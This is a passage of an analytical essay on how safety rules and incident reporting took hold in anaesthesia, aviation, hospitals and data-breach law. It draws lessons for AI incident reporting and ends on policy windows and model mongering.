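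For *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (1978), Cooper's team interviewed 47 anaesthetists at one teaching hospital and collected accounts of 359 preventable incidents. Human error accounted for 82 percent of them and outright equipment failure for 14 percent. The most common incident was a disconnection in the breathing circuit, the tubing that carries gas between the machine and the patient. Anaesthetists also changed gas flows by accident and picked up the wrong syringe. Poor equipment design contributed to many of these errors.

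The study could not show how often such mistakes happened, because interviewees described only what they remembered and were willing to admit, a limitation shared by confidential reporting systems. But it gave anaesthetists a list of specific things to prevent. Cooper told Mass General that a few colleagues had resented "an engineer telling physicians what to do".

### A television programme and a foundation

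On 22 April 1982 the ABC programme *20/20* broadcast "The Deep Sleep: 6,000 Will Die or Suffer Brain Damage". One patient in the programme was in a coma because an anaesthetist had turned off the oxygen instead of the nitrous oxide. The presenter asked how two people at a New York hospital could cover five operating rooms, and was told that "they run quickly and pray a lot". ABC's figure may have been roughly right. The Harvard anaesthetists later estimated that deaths alone came to 2,000 or more a year, among about 20 million anaesthetics.

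Many patients who arrived for surgery the next day asked whether the anaesthetist would use an oxygen analyser, which measures the oxygen in the gas they breathe. Cooper (2007), in *The APSF*, says the true answer in most cases was probably no. The programme also gave an opportunity to Ellison Pierce, a Boston anaesthetist and then the ASA's first vice president. He created an ASA committee on patient safety, and in 1984 he helped bring some 50 anaesthetists from several countries to Boston, where they argued loudly about monitoring equipment. Pierce (2007), in *Looking Back*, says he and his colleagues soon dropped the idea of attaching a safety society to an international body, because disagreement between countries would probably have prevented it from acting.

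They founded the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) in the United States in 1985. The ASA contributed $100,000, and two equipment makers, Puritan Bennett and Ohmeda, matched it. The 40-member board included manufacturers and three nurse anaesthetists, despite the political differences between nurses and doctors in the field. The foundation sent its newsletter to everyone who gave anaesthetics. It also asked Arthur Keats, who doubted that anyone could do credible research on patient safety, to set up its system for judging research proposals.

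The foundation had a conflict of interest when it advised on equipment, because companies that sold anaesthesia equipment had helped to fund it. Cooper thinks its most important early act was strongly supporting two monitoring devices. One was the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The other was the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath and can show at once that a breathing tube has gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* attributes the new attention to monitoring partly to well-designed devices, along with malpractice costs, the television programme and the foundation.

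### The Harvard rules

Malpractice costs were most pressing at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals, where anaesthetists made up 3 percent of the faculty but accounted for more than 12 percent of malpractice payouts. The hospitals were insured by CRICO, which the Harvard medical community owned. Most insurers at the time dealt with these costs by fighting claims and lobbying for limits on payouts. Cooper recalled in a PSQH letter, *CRICO’s Patient Safety Leadership*, that CRICO's director of loss prevention, James Holzer, instead asked the heads of anaesthesia to prevent the injuries.

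The heads appointed a committee under John Eichhorn, an anaesthetist, and CRICO let him read its closed claims. The committee concluded that the most common problem was inadequate monitoring of patients, and in 1985 it wrote minimum rules. An anaesthetist or nurse anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout. Someone had to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. A patient on a ventilator needed an alarm that sounded if the tubing disconnected.

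Most anaesthetists were already doing most of what the standards required. Cooper writes that the committee deliberately kept the rules palatable, to set a precedent for having such requirements at all. After an argument that almost split the committee, it left out compulsory pulse oximetry because it expected influential older colleagues to object. The final text listed oximetry as one of several acceptable ways to monitor circulation. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School (1986)* reports that the department anticipated resistance and saw none. The lack of resistance is less surprising given that the committee had removed the requirement most likely to provoke it.

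Eichhorn was also secretary of a new ASA committee on standards, which Pierce had proposed, and he brought the Harvard text to the committee before publication. The ASA version's two standards required qualified staff to be present throughout and to keep evaluating the patient's oxygenation, ventilation, circulation and temperature. The ASA's House of Delegates approved them easily, according to Eichhorn (2020) in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*. The ASA "encouraged" pulse oximetry in 1986, because not every hospital could get the devices yet, and required it from 1989.

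### How the rules became binding

Both committees called their rules "standards" rather than "guidelines" because they wanted anaesthetists to regard them as compulsory. But the ASA could not take away a doctor's licence. State medical boards could, but they took only about four disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors in 1985, according to figures from Schepers (1988) in *Preventing Malpractice*. The standards got most of their force from other institutions.

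One was the malpractice trial. A patient who sues usually needs an expert witness to tell the jury what a competent doctor would have done. Before 1986 each side could hire an anaesthetist with a different opinion about how closely to watch a patient. Afterwards the patient's expert could quote the profession's own rules. Eichhorn says that a doctor who wilfully broke them and injured someone was a "guaranteed automatic loser" in court. This slightly overstates the risk, because a patient must still prove that the breach caused the injury, and the ASA let anaesthetists waive some requirements if they had good reason. Even so, expecting to lose in court is enough reason for a doctor to follow the rules.

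Hospitals qualified for federal payments if they met the standards of the Joint Commission on the Accreditation of Hospitals, a private body. Its rules covered the staffing and delivery of anaesthesia and required quarterly reviews of the quality of anaesthesia care. A hospital that wanted the payments had to hold its doctors to these rules, which it could enforce by declining to renew a doctor's right to practise there.

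Insurers put the monitoring rules into their terms. In 1987 the Massachusetts insurance commissioner approved an agreement between the state's anaesthetists and an insurer, the Joint Underwriting Association. Anaesthetists who followed the ASA standards and used oximetry and capnography where appropriate would pay premiums 15 or 20 percent lower, depending on the type of policy. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) describes similar discounts in other states, including one in Texas that began at 6 percent and rose to 25. In Louisiana the main doctors' insurer made oximeters compulsory. Some insurers therefore asked for more than the ASA, which did not require oximetry until two years after the Massachusetts agreement.

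Regulators can also incorporate a professional standard into law, by copying its text or requiring people to follow a named document. The Massachusetts agreement came close to this, because a state official approved terms that referred to the ASA's rules. Eichhorn (2025), in *40 Years of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation*, says that many anaesthesia societies and governments around the world later adopted monitoring standards. Incorporation can lock in a rule as it stood when it was adopted, which is awkward in a field where the ASA had to revise its own text within three years.

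### When a whole industry is careless

Following the custom of one's trade is usually good evidence of care, but American courts do not treat it as a complete defence. In the leading case, the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges north from Virginia in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Four other tugs on the same route had already taken shelter behind the Delaware breakwater, and three of their masters testified that they had heard weather forecasts by radio. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* carried only their masters' own radios, neither of which worked properly.

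No statute required the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper* to carry radio receivers, but Coxe (1931) held their owner liable because radios were in almost universal use. The figure before the court, that 90 percent of coastal tugs had them, came from one captain. On appeal, in *The Tj Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) also held the owner liable, but he thought it unfair to say that there was any such custom, since only one company supplied its tugs with sets and the rest left it to their crews. He reasoned that custom could not settle the question anyway. "Courts must in the end say what is required," he wrote, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

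Lawyers often cite *The T.J. Hooper* for the proposition that an entire industry can be negligent. Judge Learned Hand's opinion says this, but he did not need it to decide the case. He also said there was no custom about carrying radio sets, because some tugs had them and others did not. Where some had thought a device necessary, he wrote, a court could at least say that they were right and "the others too slack". This narrower reasoning may be more useful to advocates. Even if most of an industry ignores a precaution, one company's adoption of it gives a court evidence against the rest.

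Courts have generally deferred more to doctors than to tug owners, letting the profession's ordinary practice define reasonable care. One exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington's supreme court found eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people so young. Where courts do defer to professional custom, a written standard is especially powerful because it changes that custom. In other industries, a trade association's code offers less protection, and a firm can comply with it and still lose in court.

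### What happened to deaths and premiums

Anaesthesia became much safer. APSF's *Pioneer in Patient Safety and Simulation Speaks at the International Forum* cites estimates that anaesthesia killed about one healthy patient in 10,000 in the 1970s and 1980s and, more recently, about one in 200,000 in developed countries. It is hard to determine how much of this improvement came from the standards.

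Eichhorn's 1989 study covered 1,001,000 relatively healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals. He reviewed the catastrophic accidents and judged that the new monitoring would have prevented most of those that happened before it was introduced. The preventable accidents had accounted for 88 percent of the malpractice payout. A later review with more patients found that the rate of catastrophic accidents had fallen more than fivefold, to almost zero. Eichhorn, who had led the writing of the rules, made these before-and-after comparisons without a control group. Harvard had also acted because its recent losses were bad, and unusually bad periods tend to improve somewhat by themselves.

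Insurers' prices are a more independent measure. In Massachusetts, the Joint Underwriting Association scored each specialty's risk relative to the lowest-risk group of doctors. Between 1988 and 1990, the score for anaesthetists who followed its rules fell from 5 to 3, and the price of their policy before the discount fell from $24,268 to $17,219. At Harvard, anaesthetists' premiums fell by a third in 1989 alone (Holzer 1989, *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*). Eichhorn puts the total fall there at 66 percent between 1986 and 1991.

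Some of the reduction in premiums had nothing to do with anaesthesia, because malpractice insurance was getting cheaper for many doctors. Some was a reward that insurers had agreed to pay for compliance before they knew whether it would work. Better evidence comes from the Massachusetts score, which compares anaesthetists with other doctors, and from the association's record of claims for injuries from lack of oxygen. The association had received six to eight of these claims a year since 1975. It received six more in the second half of 1987, none against anaesthetists in the programme, and only two between January 1988 and February 1990. Even this evidence is not conclusive, because the anaesthetists who joined first may have been the most careful. Patients also often take a year or more to claim, so the latest counts were probably too low.

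Holzer said he was crediting the foundation and the ASA "without benefit of scientific analysis". Pierce, in *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining*, also thought the standards were largely responsible, but he acknowledged others disagreed and listed better training, better practitioners and better-organised departments as possible causes. *The impact of “To Err Is Human” on patient safety in anesthesiology* argues that the gains far exceeded what technology alone could have produced. The standards probably prevented injuries, but nobody can say what share of the improvement they explain.

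### The trial that found no difference

The best test of pulse oximetry came too late to affect the ASA's decision. Danish researchers randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to be monitored with or without an oximeter in the operating theatre and the recovery room. Staff diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often in the patients with oximeters. But Johannessen, Rasmussen and colleagues (1991) gave the main result in their title, *Pulse Oximetry does not reduce post-operative complications*. In the full results, published in 1993, 10 percent of the oximeter group and 9.4 percent of the other group had at least one complication after surgery, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Signs of poor blood supply to the heart during surgery were less common with oximeters, but about the same number of patients in each group died in hospital.

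The trial was too small to settle whether oximeters prevent anaesthetic deaths. If anaesthesia kills one patient in 10,000 and an oximeter would prevent half of those deaths, the researchers, with about 10,400 patients in each group, could expect one such death without oximeters and perhaps none with them. They would have needed about 470,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that benefit at the usual level of statistical significance. The trial is much better evidence about ordinary complications, which affected about one patient in ten. Oximeters did not noticeably reduce those, and anyone who had recommended them for that purpose was probably wrong.

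Eichhorn argues that a proper trial of the monitoring standards was impossible, partly because of the numbers and partly because no ethical doctor could leave a control group unmonitored. He is right about the numbers. His ethical argument is convincing for the rule about staying in the room, but weaker for individual devices, since the Danish researchers withheld oximeters from half their patients. Making a device compulsory can make it much harder to test, as American researchers would have found after 1989, when withholding an oximeter meant breaching the ASA's standard.

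Even so, the ASA's decision was reasonable. Doctors knew how the accidents happened: a tube came loose, the patient stopped getting oxygen, and brain damage followed within minutes unless someone noticed. An alarm or an oximeter gives earlier warning, costs little and is unlikely to hurt anyone. A rare, severe and well-understood accident with a cheap remedy is about the best case for acting without a trial. The argument would be much weaker for an expensive precaution, or for a danger whose causes nobody had worked out.

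### Conditions that helped, and what the rules left out

The standards went from a group of Boston hospitals to a national vote in about a year because few people had to agree. Eichhorn chaired the Harvard committee, served as secretary of the ASA committee and edited the foundation's newsletter. Cooper sat on the Harvard committee and also on the foundation's executive committee, alongside Holzer, the insurer.

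The injuries were also easy to see and to trace. A healthy person went in for a minor operation and did not wake up, and the family could find out who had been in charge. The shipyard workers that Felstiner and colleagues described, by contrast, took years to recognise that they had been injured. The remedy was cheap, and most anaesthetists already practised much of it, so the standards mainly had to change how a reluctant minority worked. Finally, the anaesthetists who could prevent accidents were also paying high insurance premiums because of them. At Harvard, the savings from fewer accidents went to an insurer that the medical community owned. CRICO later used the same incentive for training. According to Cooper's letter, anaesthetists who practise emergencies in a simulator and complete some shorter activities pay 35 percent less than those who do not.

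The rules were weakest where safety would have cost anaesthetists income. Schepers, writing as a law student in 1988, pointed out that an anaesthetist could earn more by loosely supervising several nurse anaesthetists in different rooms than by looking after one patient. The nurses' training varied widely, and a supervisor several rooms away might arrive too late in an emergency. One study of claims had attributed some accidents to supervisors having too many cases. The standards required someone qualified in each room but did not limit how many rooms one doctor could supervise, and the ASA officially held that how its members were paid was not a matter of professional ethics. Schepers also warned of a "masking effect", in which weak standards make a profession look as though it has dealt with its problems.

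The ASA has since become much more cautious. Eichhorn thinks it is highly unlikely to write any more detailed "standards of care", partly because of their consequences in court. It now issues "practice parameters" after exhaustive literature searches and statistical review, although some anaesthetists say that patients' lawyers treat these as standards too. Compulsory oximetry might not have passed such a review with the evidence available in 1989.

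## Getting people to report accidents and near misses

Cooper could list the mistakes that endanger anaesthetised patients because colleagues agreed to describe their own. Few industries have an interviewer like him, and people who have made a dangerous mistake usually have good reasons to keep quiet. A pilot who descends too early knows best what was confusing about the instructions, but may lose their licence for explaining it. If a company tells customers it has lost their records, they may take their business elsewhere.

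Advocates have two ways to get people to report accidents and near misses. The first is to keep reports confidential, protect the people who send them and use the information only to prevent accidents. American aviation has had a confidential system since 1976. The second is to make disclosure compulsory, so that customers, courts and regulators can hold someone to account. American companies that lose personal data have faced compulsory disclosure since 2003.

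### Two flights on the same approach

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport near Washington in cloud, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots and told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, but nobody had a reliable way to warn pilots at other airlines.

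The United flight was a near miss, an event that caused no harm but could easily have done so. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a study of hospital reporting, gives the usual reasons for collecting reports of such events. Many near misses usually come before a serious accident and share its causes, and witnesses know details they will soon forget. Flight 514 fits this pattern, though not every kind of accident does.

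In May 1975 the FAA announced a confidential reporting programme that would not punish the people who used it. But the FAA also licensed pilots and penalised them for breaking its rules. According to *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, it quickly recognised that this would make people less likely to trust a programme it ran itself. It asked NASA, which did aviation research and had no power to punish anyone, to receive the reports. The two agencies signed an agreement in August, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

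Protection for people who filed reports was harder to settle. Linda Connell, a later director of the system, told the pilots' association AOPA that James Dow, then acting head of the FAA, insisted on strong immunity despite a "significant bureaucratic battle". She also said that the legislation helped build trust by naming NASA as the recipient of the reports instead of letting the FAA choose any outside body.

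### What happens to a report

A pilot who mishears an instruction and levels off 500 feet too high can send NASA an account of what happened, with a name and contact details on a detachable strip. An analyst with experience in that branch of aviation reads the report and may phone the pilot to clarify a point. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, and removes anything else from the report that could identify the pilot.

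Analysts classify what went wrong in each report and look for similar ones. If they see a hazard, such as two radio beacons with names that sound alike, they alert an organisation that can fix it, though NASA can't order a correction. NASA also puts many of the anonymised reports in a public database and prints extracts in a monthly newsletter.

The stamped strip matters if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, for example from a controller. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has no other violation on record from the past five years. It cannot use the report as evidence. None of this protection covers accidents or crimes, which are outside the programme.

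NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It has issued about 8,150 alerts, or one for every 280 reports. In February 2026, it received fewer reports than usual, 8,846, and issued 36 alerts.

The reports sent to NASA are not a representative sample of what goes wrong. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53 percent of the February reports, while mechanics sent 3 percent. Pilots have more to gain from the FAA's waiver, and a pilot who thinks a controller noticed a mistake has more reason to report it than one who thinks nobody did. NASA also does not verify the reports, so they are only people's accounts of what happened.

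NASA credits the system with contributing to several safety measures, including the 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. It acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The evidence for the system is mostly examples of hazards that someone reported and someone else then fixed, and little is lost if an alert turns out to be wrong.

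### Hospitals copy the idea

In November 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, published *To Err Is Human*. It estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. Critics disputed how many of those patients would have lived with better care, but the estimate got the attention of Congress and the press. The institute recommended compulsory reports to state governments when patients died or suffered serious harm, and voluntary, confidential reports of lesser errors.

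NASA agreed in May 2000 to build a copy of its aviation reporting system for the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans. NASA still offers this Patient Safety Reporting System to hospitals. Most hospitals, however, set up their own systems, in which staff report to their employer.

These hospital systems miss much of the harm done to patients. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* that they captured only 14 percent of the harm done to patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people. Reviewers later identified cases of harm among patients from October 2018 and asked the hospitals whether their systems had recorded each one. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance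 systems*, the hospitals had recorded only 94 of the 266 events, or about a third, and missed 49 percent. The answer was unclear for the other 16 percent.

Fear of punishment only partly explains why hospital staff don't report harm. According to *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, events often went unrecorded because staff didn't regard them as harm or said that recording them was not standard practice. The hospitals investigated few of the events they did record, and made changes after even fewer.

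Many events go unreported even when reporting is compulsory. The inspector general's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that, of 94 patient harm events hospitals had recorded, they were required to report 15 to the state or to the agency that runs Medicare, and they reported five. Nursing homes must record residents' falls in assessments they send to the government, but they left out 43 percent of the falls that caused major injury.

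England's health service set up a national reporting system in 2003, and by 2018 staff had submitted more than 4 million reports. But *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* cites long-term studies that found little evidence that care had become safer. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* raises a similar concern about the United States and adds that doctors rarely file reports, though theirs would often be the most useful.

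Several differences probably explain why the aviation model worked much less well in healthcare. Pilots report to an outside body, while nurses usually report to the employer that decides their promotions. The FAA's waiver removes a penalty that pilots fear, but state medical boards seldom disciplined doctors, who had more to fear from patients' lawyers. Aviation hazards are also easier to fix centrally. Correcting a confusing approach chart protects every crew that uses it, whereas a medication mix-up may depend on how one ward stores its drugs.

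### Why more reports can mean fewer accidents

The number of reports an organisation receives depends on how much activity there is, how often something goes wrong and what share of those events people report. A change in the total could come from any of these.

An airline with more incidents can receive fewer reports if its crews report a smaller share of them. Suppose two airlines each operate 10,000 flights a year. The first has 100 incidents, and its crews report 80 percent of them, so it receives 80 reports. The second has 200 incidents, but its crews report only 20 percent, so it receives 40.

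The next year the second airline cuts its incidents by a quarter, to 150, and persuades its crews to report 60 percent of them, so it receives 90 reports. A newspaper could truthfully print that reports of danger had more than doubled, even though the airline had become safer. If managers had promised bonuses for a low number of reports, they would have rewarded crews for not reporting incidents.

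Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing what share of incidents people report. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, an industry body, received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June through its reporting programme for operators of hired aircraft. According to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025), the foundation suggested that winter weather and holiday traffic had raised the earlier figures, or that operators had become safer, but warned that employees might be taking part less. AIN thought lower participation was more likely, because reports through other channels, including NASA's, had stayed high. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation still saw the year's fall as an encouraging sign of safety, but promised to watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

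Measuring harm without relying on reports avoids this problem. The inspector general's reviewers examined the care of a sample of hospital patients and found harm to 27 percent of Medicare patients in October 2008 and 25 percent in October 2018. Over the same period, the share of harmful events that hospitals recorded rose from about 14 percent to at least a third. Anyone relying on the hospitals' own records would have concluded that care had become much more dangerous, although the rate of harm had hardly changed.

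### A letter to every customer

California passed the first American law on data breaches in 2002, effective July 2003. It required businesses and state agencies that lost control of personal information to promptly tell the people affected. Hackers had broken into the state's payroll database in spring 2002, and the legislators' own records were in it. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the measure, said it was meant to let people at risk of identity theft protect themselves and to give organisations a reason to look after personal data better.

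The duty to notify depends on where the customer lives, so an Oregon shop that loses a Californian's details must follow California's law. In early 2005, after criminals obtained records from the data broker ChoicePoint, the company at first wrote only to Californians. Officials in other states demanded the same for their residents, and the company then notified people across the country. Eight states adopted laws that took effect that year, and nineteen more followed in 2006. By the end of 2009, 45 states had such laws, and by 2018 all 50 did. The pattern resembles the cascade that Finnemore and Sikkink describe.

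Some of these laws require a letter whenever an outsider has probably obtained the data, and others only if harm to the customer is likely. In the early years, maximum penalties ranged from $10,000 in Arizona to $500,000 in Florida. California has kept amending its law, and since January 2026 it has given companies 30 days from discovering a breach to notify affected residents.

### Whether the letters reduced identity theft

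Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that adopting a disclosure law reduced identity theft by 6.1 percent on average. They used victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, from 2002 to 2009, grouped by state and half-year into 800 observations. They compared the change in a state after its law took effect with the change over the same period in states that had no law yet. They also allowed for differences in income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud and related laws on credit reports.

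This method could mislead if states had passed laws because identity theft was getting worse there, but Romanosky and colleagues found that states with more identity theft had not adopted laws earlier or faster than the others. An earlier version of the paper estimated the reduction at 5.7 percent (plausible range 1.7 to 9.8 percent). When they analysed complaints per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the reduction was only about 4 percent and the statistical evidence for it was weak. Stricter laws were no more effective than lenient ones.

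Romanosky and colleagues' estimate of a 6.1 percent fall in identity theft is hard to reconcile with how customers responded to breach notices. They describe it as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but the complaints they analysed covered all identity theft. By their own figures, breaches caused at most 35 percent of that total, so the laws would have had to prevent at least 17 percent of the thefts that breaches caused. Yet fewer than 10 percent of the 163,000 people whom ChoicePoint notified accepted its offer of free credit monitoring, and 44 percent of identity-theft victims in one survey had ignored letters about a breach. Better security at companies could account for the rest of the fall, but Romanosky and colleagues did not measure it.

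*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) used a longer run of FTC data and estimated the effect of each provision of the laws separately. It compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states. The basic duty to notify customers reduced complaints by about 3 to 5 percent, as did giving customers a right to sue. Requiring companies to tell a state regulator reduced complaints by about 10 percent. Complaints rose by about 5 percent where companies had to send letters even about breaches they judged to be low-risk.

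That increase could mean that people who receive too many warnings stop reading them. But complaints to the FTC have the same weakness as reports from pilots, so it could also mean that warnings prompt people to notice and report thefts they would otherwise have missed. The larger effect of telling a regulator is easier to explain, because a regulator can investigate and seek compensation, while most customers can do little except watch their accounts.

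Researchers disagree about whether breach notification laws reduced breaches. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no later fall in the misuse of data. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports significantly fewer breaches at companies subject to the laws, and finds that these companies were more likely to appoint executives with expertise in information technology. Any count of breaches is hard to interpret because companies had little reason to disclose them until the laws required it. A law that prevented some breaches and exposed others could leave the count unchanged.

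Disclosing a breach often cost companies little. One study found that a company's share price fell by 0.6 percent on the day it disclosed a breach and that the effect soon faded. The owner of T.J. Maxx estimated that a breach of more than 47 million customer records cost it $178 million, and a year later its quarterly profit was up by 47 percent. Breach disclosure laws have probably reduced identity theft a little. They also gave people information they were entitled to, which is a good reason to have them even if their effect on crime is small.

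### Immunity and the people who were hurt

A promise of immunity can deprive an injured person of evidence, compensation or an admission of fault. The aviation system mostly avoids this conflict because it excludes accidents. Nobody is injured when a pilot levels off at the wrong altitude, so the FAA's waiver takes nothing from a victim. The regulation that NASA cites limits only the FAA's use of the reports and does not stop a passenger from suing an airline, although *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) lists a shield against civil liability among the system's protections.

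Hospital reports often concern a patient who has been hurt. Under the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, reports that a hospital prepares for a registered safety organisation are confidential, and patients generally can't use them in court, though the medical record remains available. Supporters of this arrangement argue that patients lose nothing, because staff would not have written candid reports without the promise of confidentiality. This argument is fair for a single report but less convincing when a hospital has received ten reports about the same faulty pump, because those reports could prove that managers knew of the danger before the next patient was hurt.

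In 2004, Florida's voters amended the state constitution to give patients the right to see a hospital's records of adverse incidents, including events that could have caused injury but did not. A hospital later argued that the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act overrode this right, but the state's supreme court rejected that argument in 2017. Patients may therefore be able to get near-miss reports more easily in Florida than in other states.

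An injured person loses relatively little if the promise made to people who report keeps their reports out of court but leaves the underlying facts open to investigation. The injured person loses much more if the promise forgives the conduct itself, unless they can get compensation elsewhere. American vaccine law limits lawsuits against manufacturers and doctors, but a public fund compensates people for certain injuries without requiring them to prove fault.

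The benefits of immunity are also less certain than its supporters suggest. Gailmard and colleagues say that confidential reporting has significantly improved safety culture in aviation, but they rely on a paper by Connell, who ran the reporting system. In hospitals, protection won't get staff to report events they don't regard as harm.

### What other sectors can borrow

Gailmard and colleagues examined 11 American reporting systems, covering medicines, vaccines, vehicles, aviation and computer security, to learn how to design one for artificial intelligence. They recommend requiring companies to report a short list of severe events and letting everyone else report lesser ones voluntarily. The US medical-device system already works this way, requiring reports from manufacturers and accepting voluntary ones from patients and doctors.

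Some proposals would protect companies that report promptly and honestly from penalties, unless there was wilful negligence or misconduct. They would also offer reporters something in return, such as access to data from the whole industry. Data access is a better incentive for companies than for individuals, because a company can use the data to improve its product, while a pilot or nurse mostly wants to keep their job.

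The argument for a short list is that broad criteria bury regulators in trivial reports, and Kesari's finding about letters for low-risk breaches supports this. But hospital staff missed harm when their hospitals defined it narrowly. Both findings are consistent with a short list that leaves little to the reporter's judgement. For example, "any death during routine surgery" is narrow and hard to dispute, while "serious avoidable harm" lets a hospital decide that the harm was not serious or could not have been avoided.

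Gailmard and colleagues also want regulators to revise the list regularly, as California has revised its breach law, and to send reports to whichever agency has the right expertise. They argue that outside researchers should have access to anonymised data, and cite an academic partnership set up in 1998 that detected harmful reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners which clinical trials and routine reports had missed.

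Regulators can't tell whether 50 incident reports about a product are alarming without knowing how many people use it and how often. Airlines already publish how many flights they operate. A software company may treat its usage figures as a trade secret, so regulators would learn much more from mandatory incident reports if companies also had to report usage.

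## Choosing when to act: disasters, prepared proposals and early rules

California's legislators passed a data-breach law only after hackers had accessed the legislators' own records. Advocates of a safety rule therefore have to think about timing as well as evidence. They can prepare a proposal and wait for a disaster to build support for it, or they can press for a rule before anyone is hurt.

### Policy windows and focusing events

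John Kingdon's 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, explains why some proposals lie unused for years and then become law in weeks. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently. The problem stream contains the problems competing for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists draft and criticise solutions, often with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that even the appointment of one judge can affect it. During a policy window, a brief opportunity for change, someone can join the three streams, usually by persuading officials that an existing proposal fits a problem that has just begun to worry them.

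If Kingdon was right, a law passed after a disaster should contain measures that people drafted earlier for other reasons, which can be checked against cases. Much of the rest of his theory is harder to test. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, more than 30,000 works cite Kingdon's book, but critics complain that researchers rarely define or measure its terms consistently. Researchers can also easily reason in a circle, deciding that a window was open because a law passed and then using the window to explain the law.

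In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Birkland (1997) studied one kind of event that opens policy windows, the focusing event. This is a sudden, visible disaster or scandal that draws attention to a problem. The public learns of it at about the same time as officials do, so officials cannot manage the news quietly. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. In the clearest case, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after fourteen years of deadlock over oil-spill legislation.

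### Model mongering

Most campaigners can't create an opportunity for reform, so Braithwaite and Drahos (1999), in *Ratcheting Up and Driving Down Global Regulatory Standards*, advise them to prepare for one. They had interviewed 500 people involved in making international business regulation. They recommend that campaign groups replace the strategic plan that ranks issues by importance with a wide variety of ready reform plans, and move staff and money to the relevant one as soon as a disaster happens.

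They also advise campaigners to accept weak agreements, because a vague treaty gives governments something to amend. Nearly all the international agreements they studied at first deeply disappointed the groups that had lobbied for them. Governments then strengthened the agreements after a disaster alarmed the public, and again after a later disaster.

Braithwaite and Drahos call the other half of their strategy model mongering, preparing draft rules and offering them in many places until one is adopted. A country may adopt the model because its firms would gain from being first. Those firms then want other countries to impose the same rule on their competitors. In 1977 environmentalists won an amendment on the ozone layer to the US Clean Air Act. The chemical industry was divided over it because DuPont, the biggest producer of the chemicals concerned, expected to make large profits from substitutes.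 American companies and eventually the American government helped the environmentalists persuade Europe, and the Montreal Protocol followed in 1987.

Governments copy each other. *Modelling, Globalization and the Politics of Empowerment* (2020) points out that most developed countries set up national environmental agencies in 1971 and 1972, although their pollution problems were very different. It is less clear how often campaigners can exploit this. Ghosh (2005), in *Modeling Globalization from the Bottom Up*, a review of the book behind the article, quotes the book's conclusion that model mongering by campaign groups can succeed, "but against the odds". The advice to follow disasters also has a drawback, because a group that takes it will work on whatever has just gone wrong, which may not be the greatest danger, and will not act on a danger that has not yet caused a disaster.

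### A bill about prices and a scandal about safety

The US drug law of 1962 fits Kingdon's theory very closely. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry for 17 months, mainly because he thought its prices were outrageous. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) gives the example of Orinase, a diabetes tablet that cost one cent to make and sold for 14 cents because its maker had based the price on insulin's. Kefauver's bill would have made companies license a new drug to competitors after three years for an 8 percent fee. It would also have required proof that drugs worked and given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over advertising claims.

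The drug companies called the bill an attack on free enterprise, a serious charge during the Cold War. The American Medical Association, which depended on drug advertising in its journal, argued that only practising doctors could judge whether a drug worked. Kefauver refused to drop any provision, and the Kennedy administration stopped supporting the bill.

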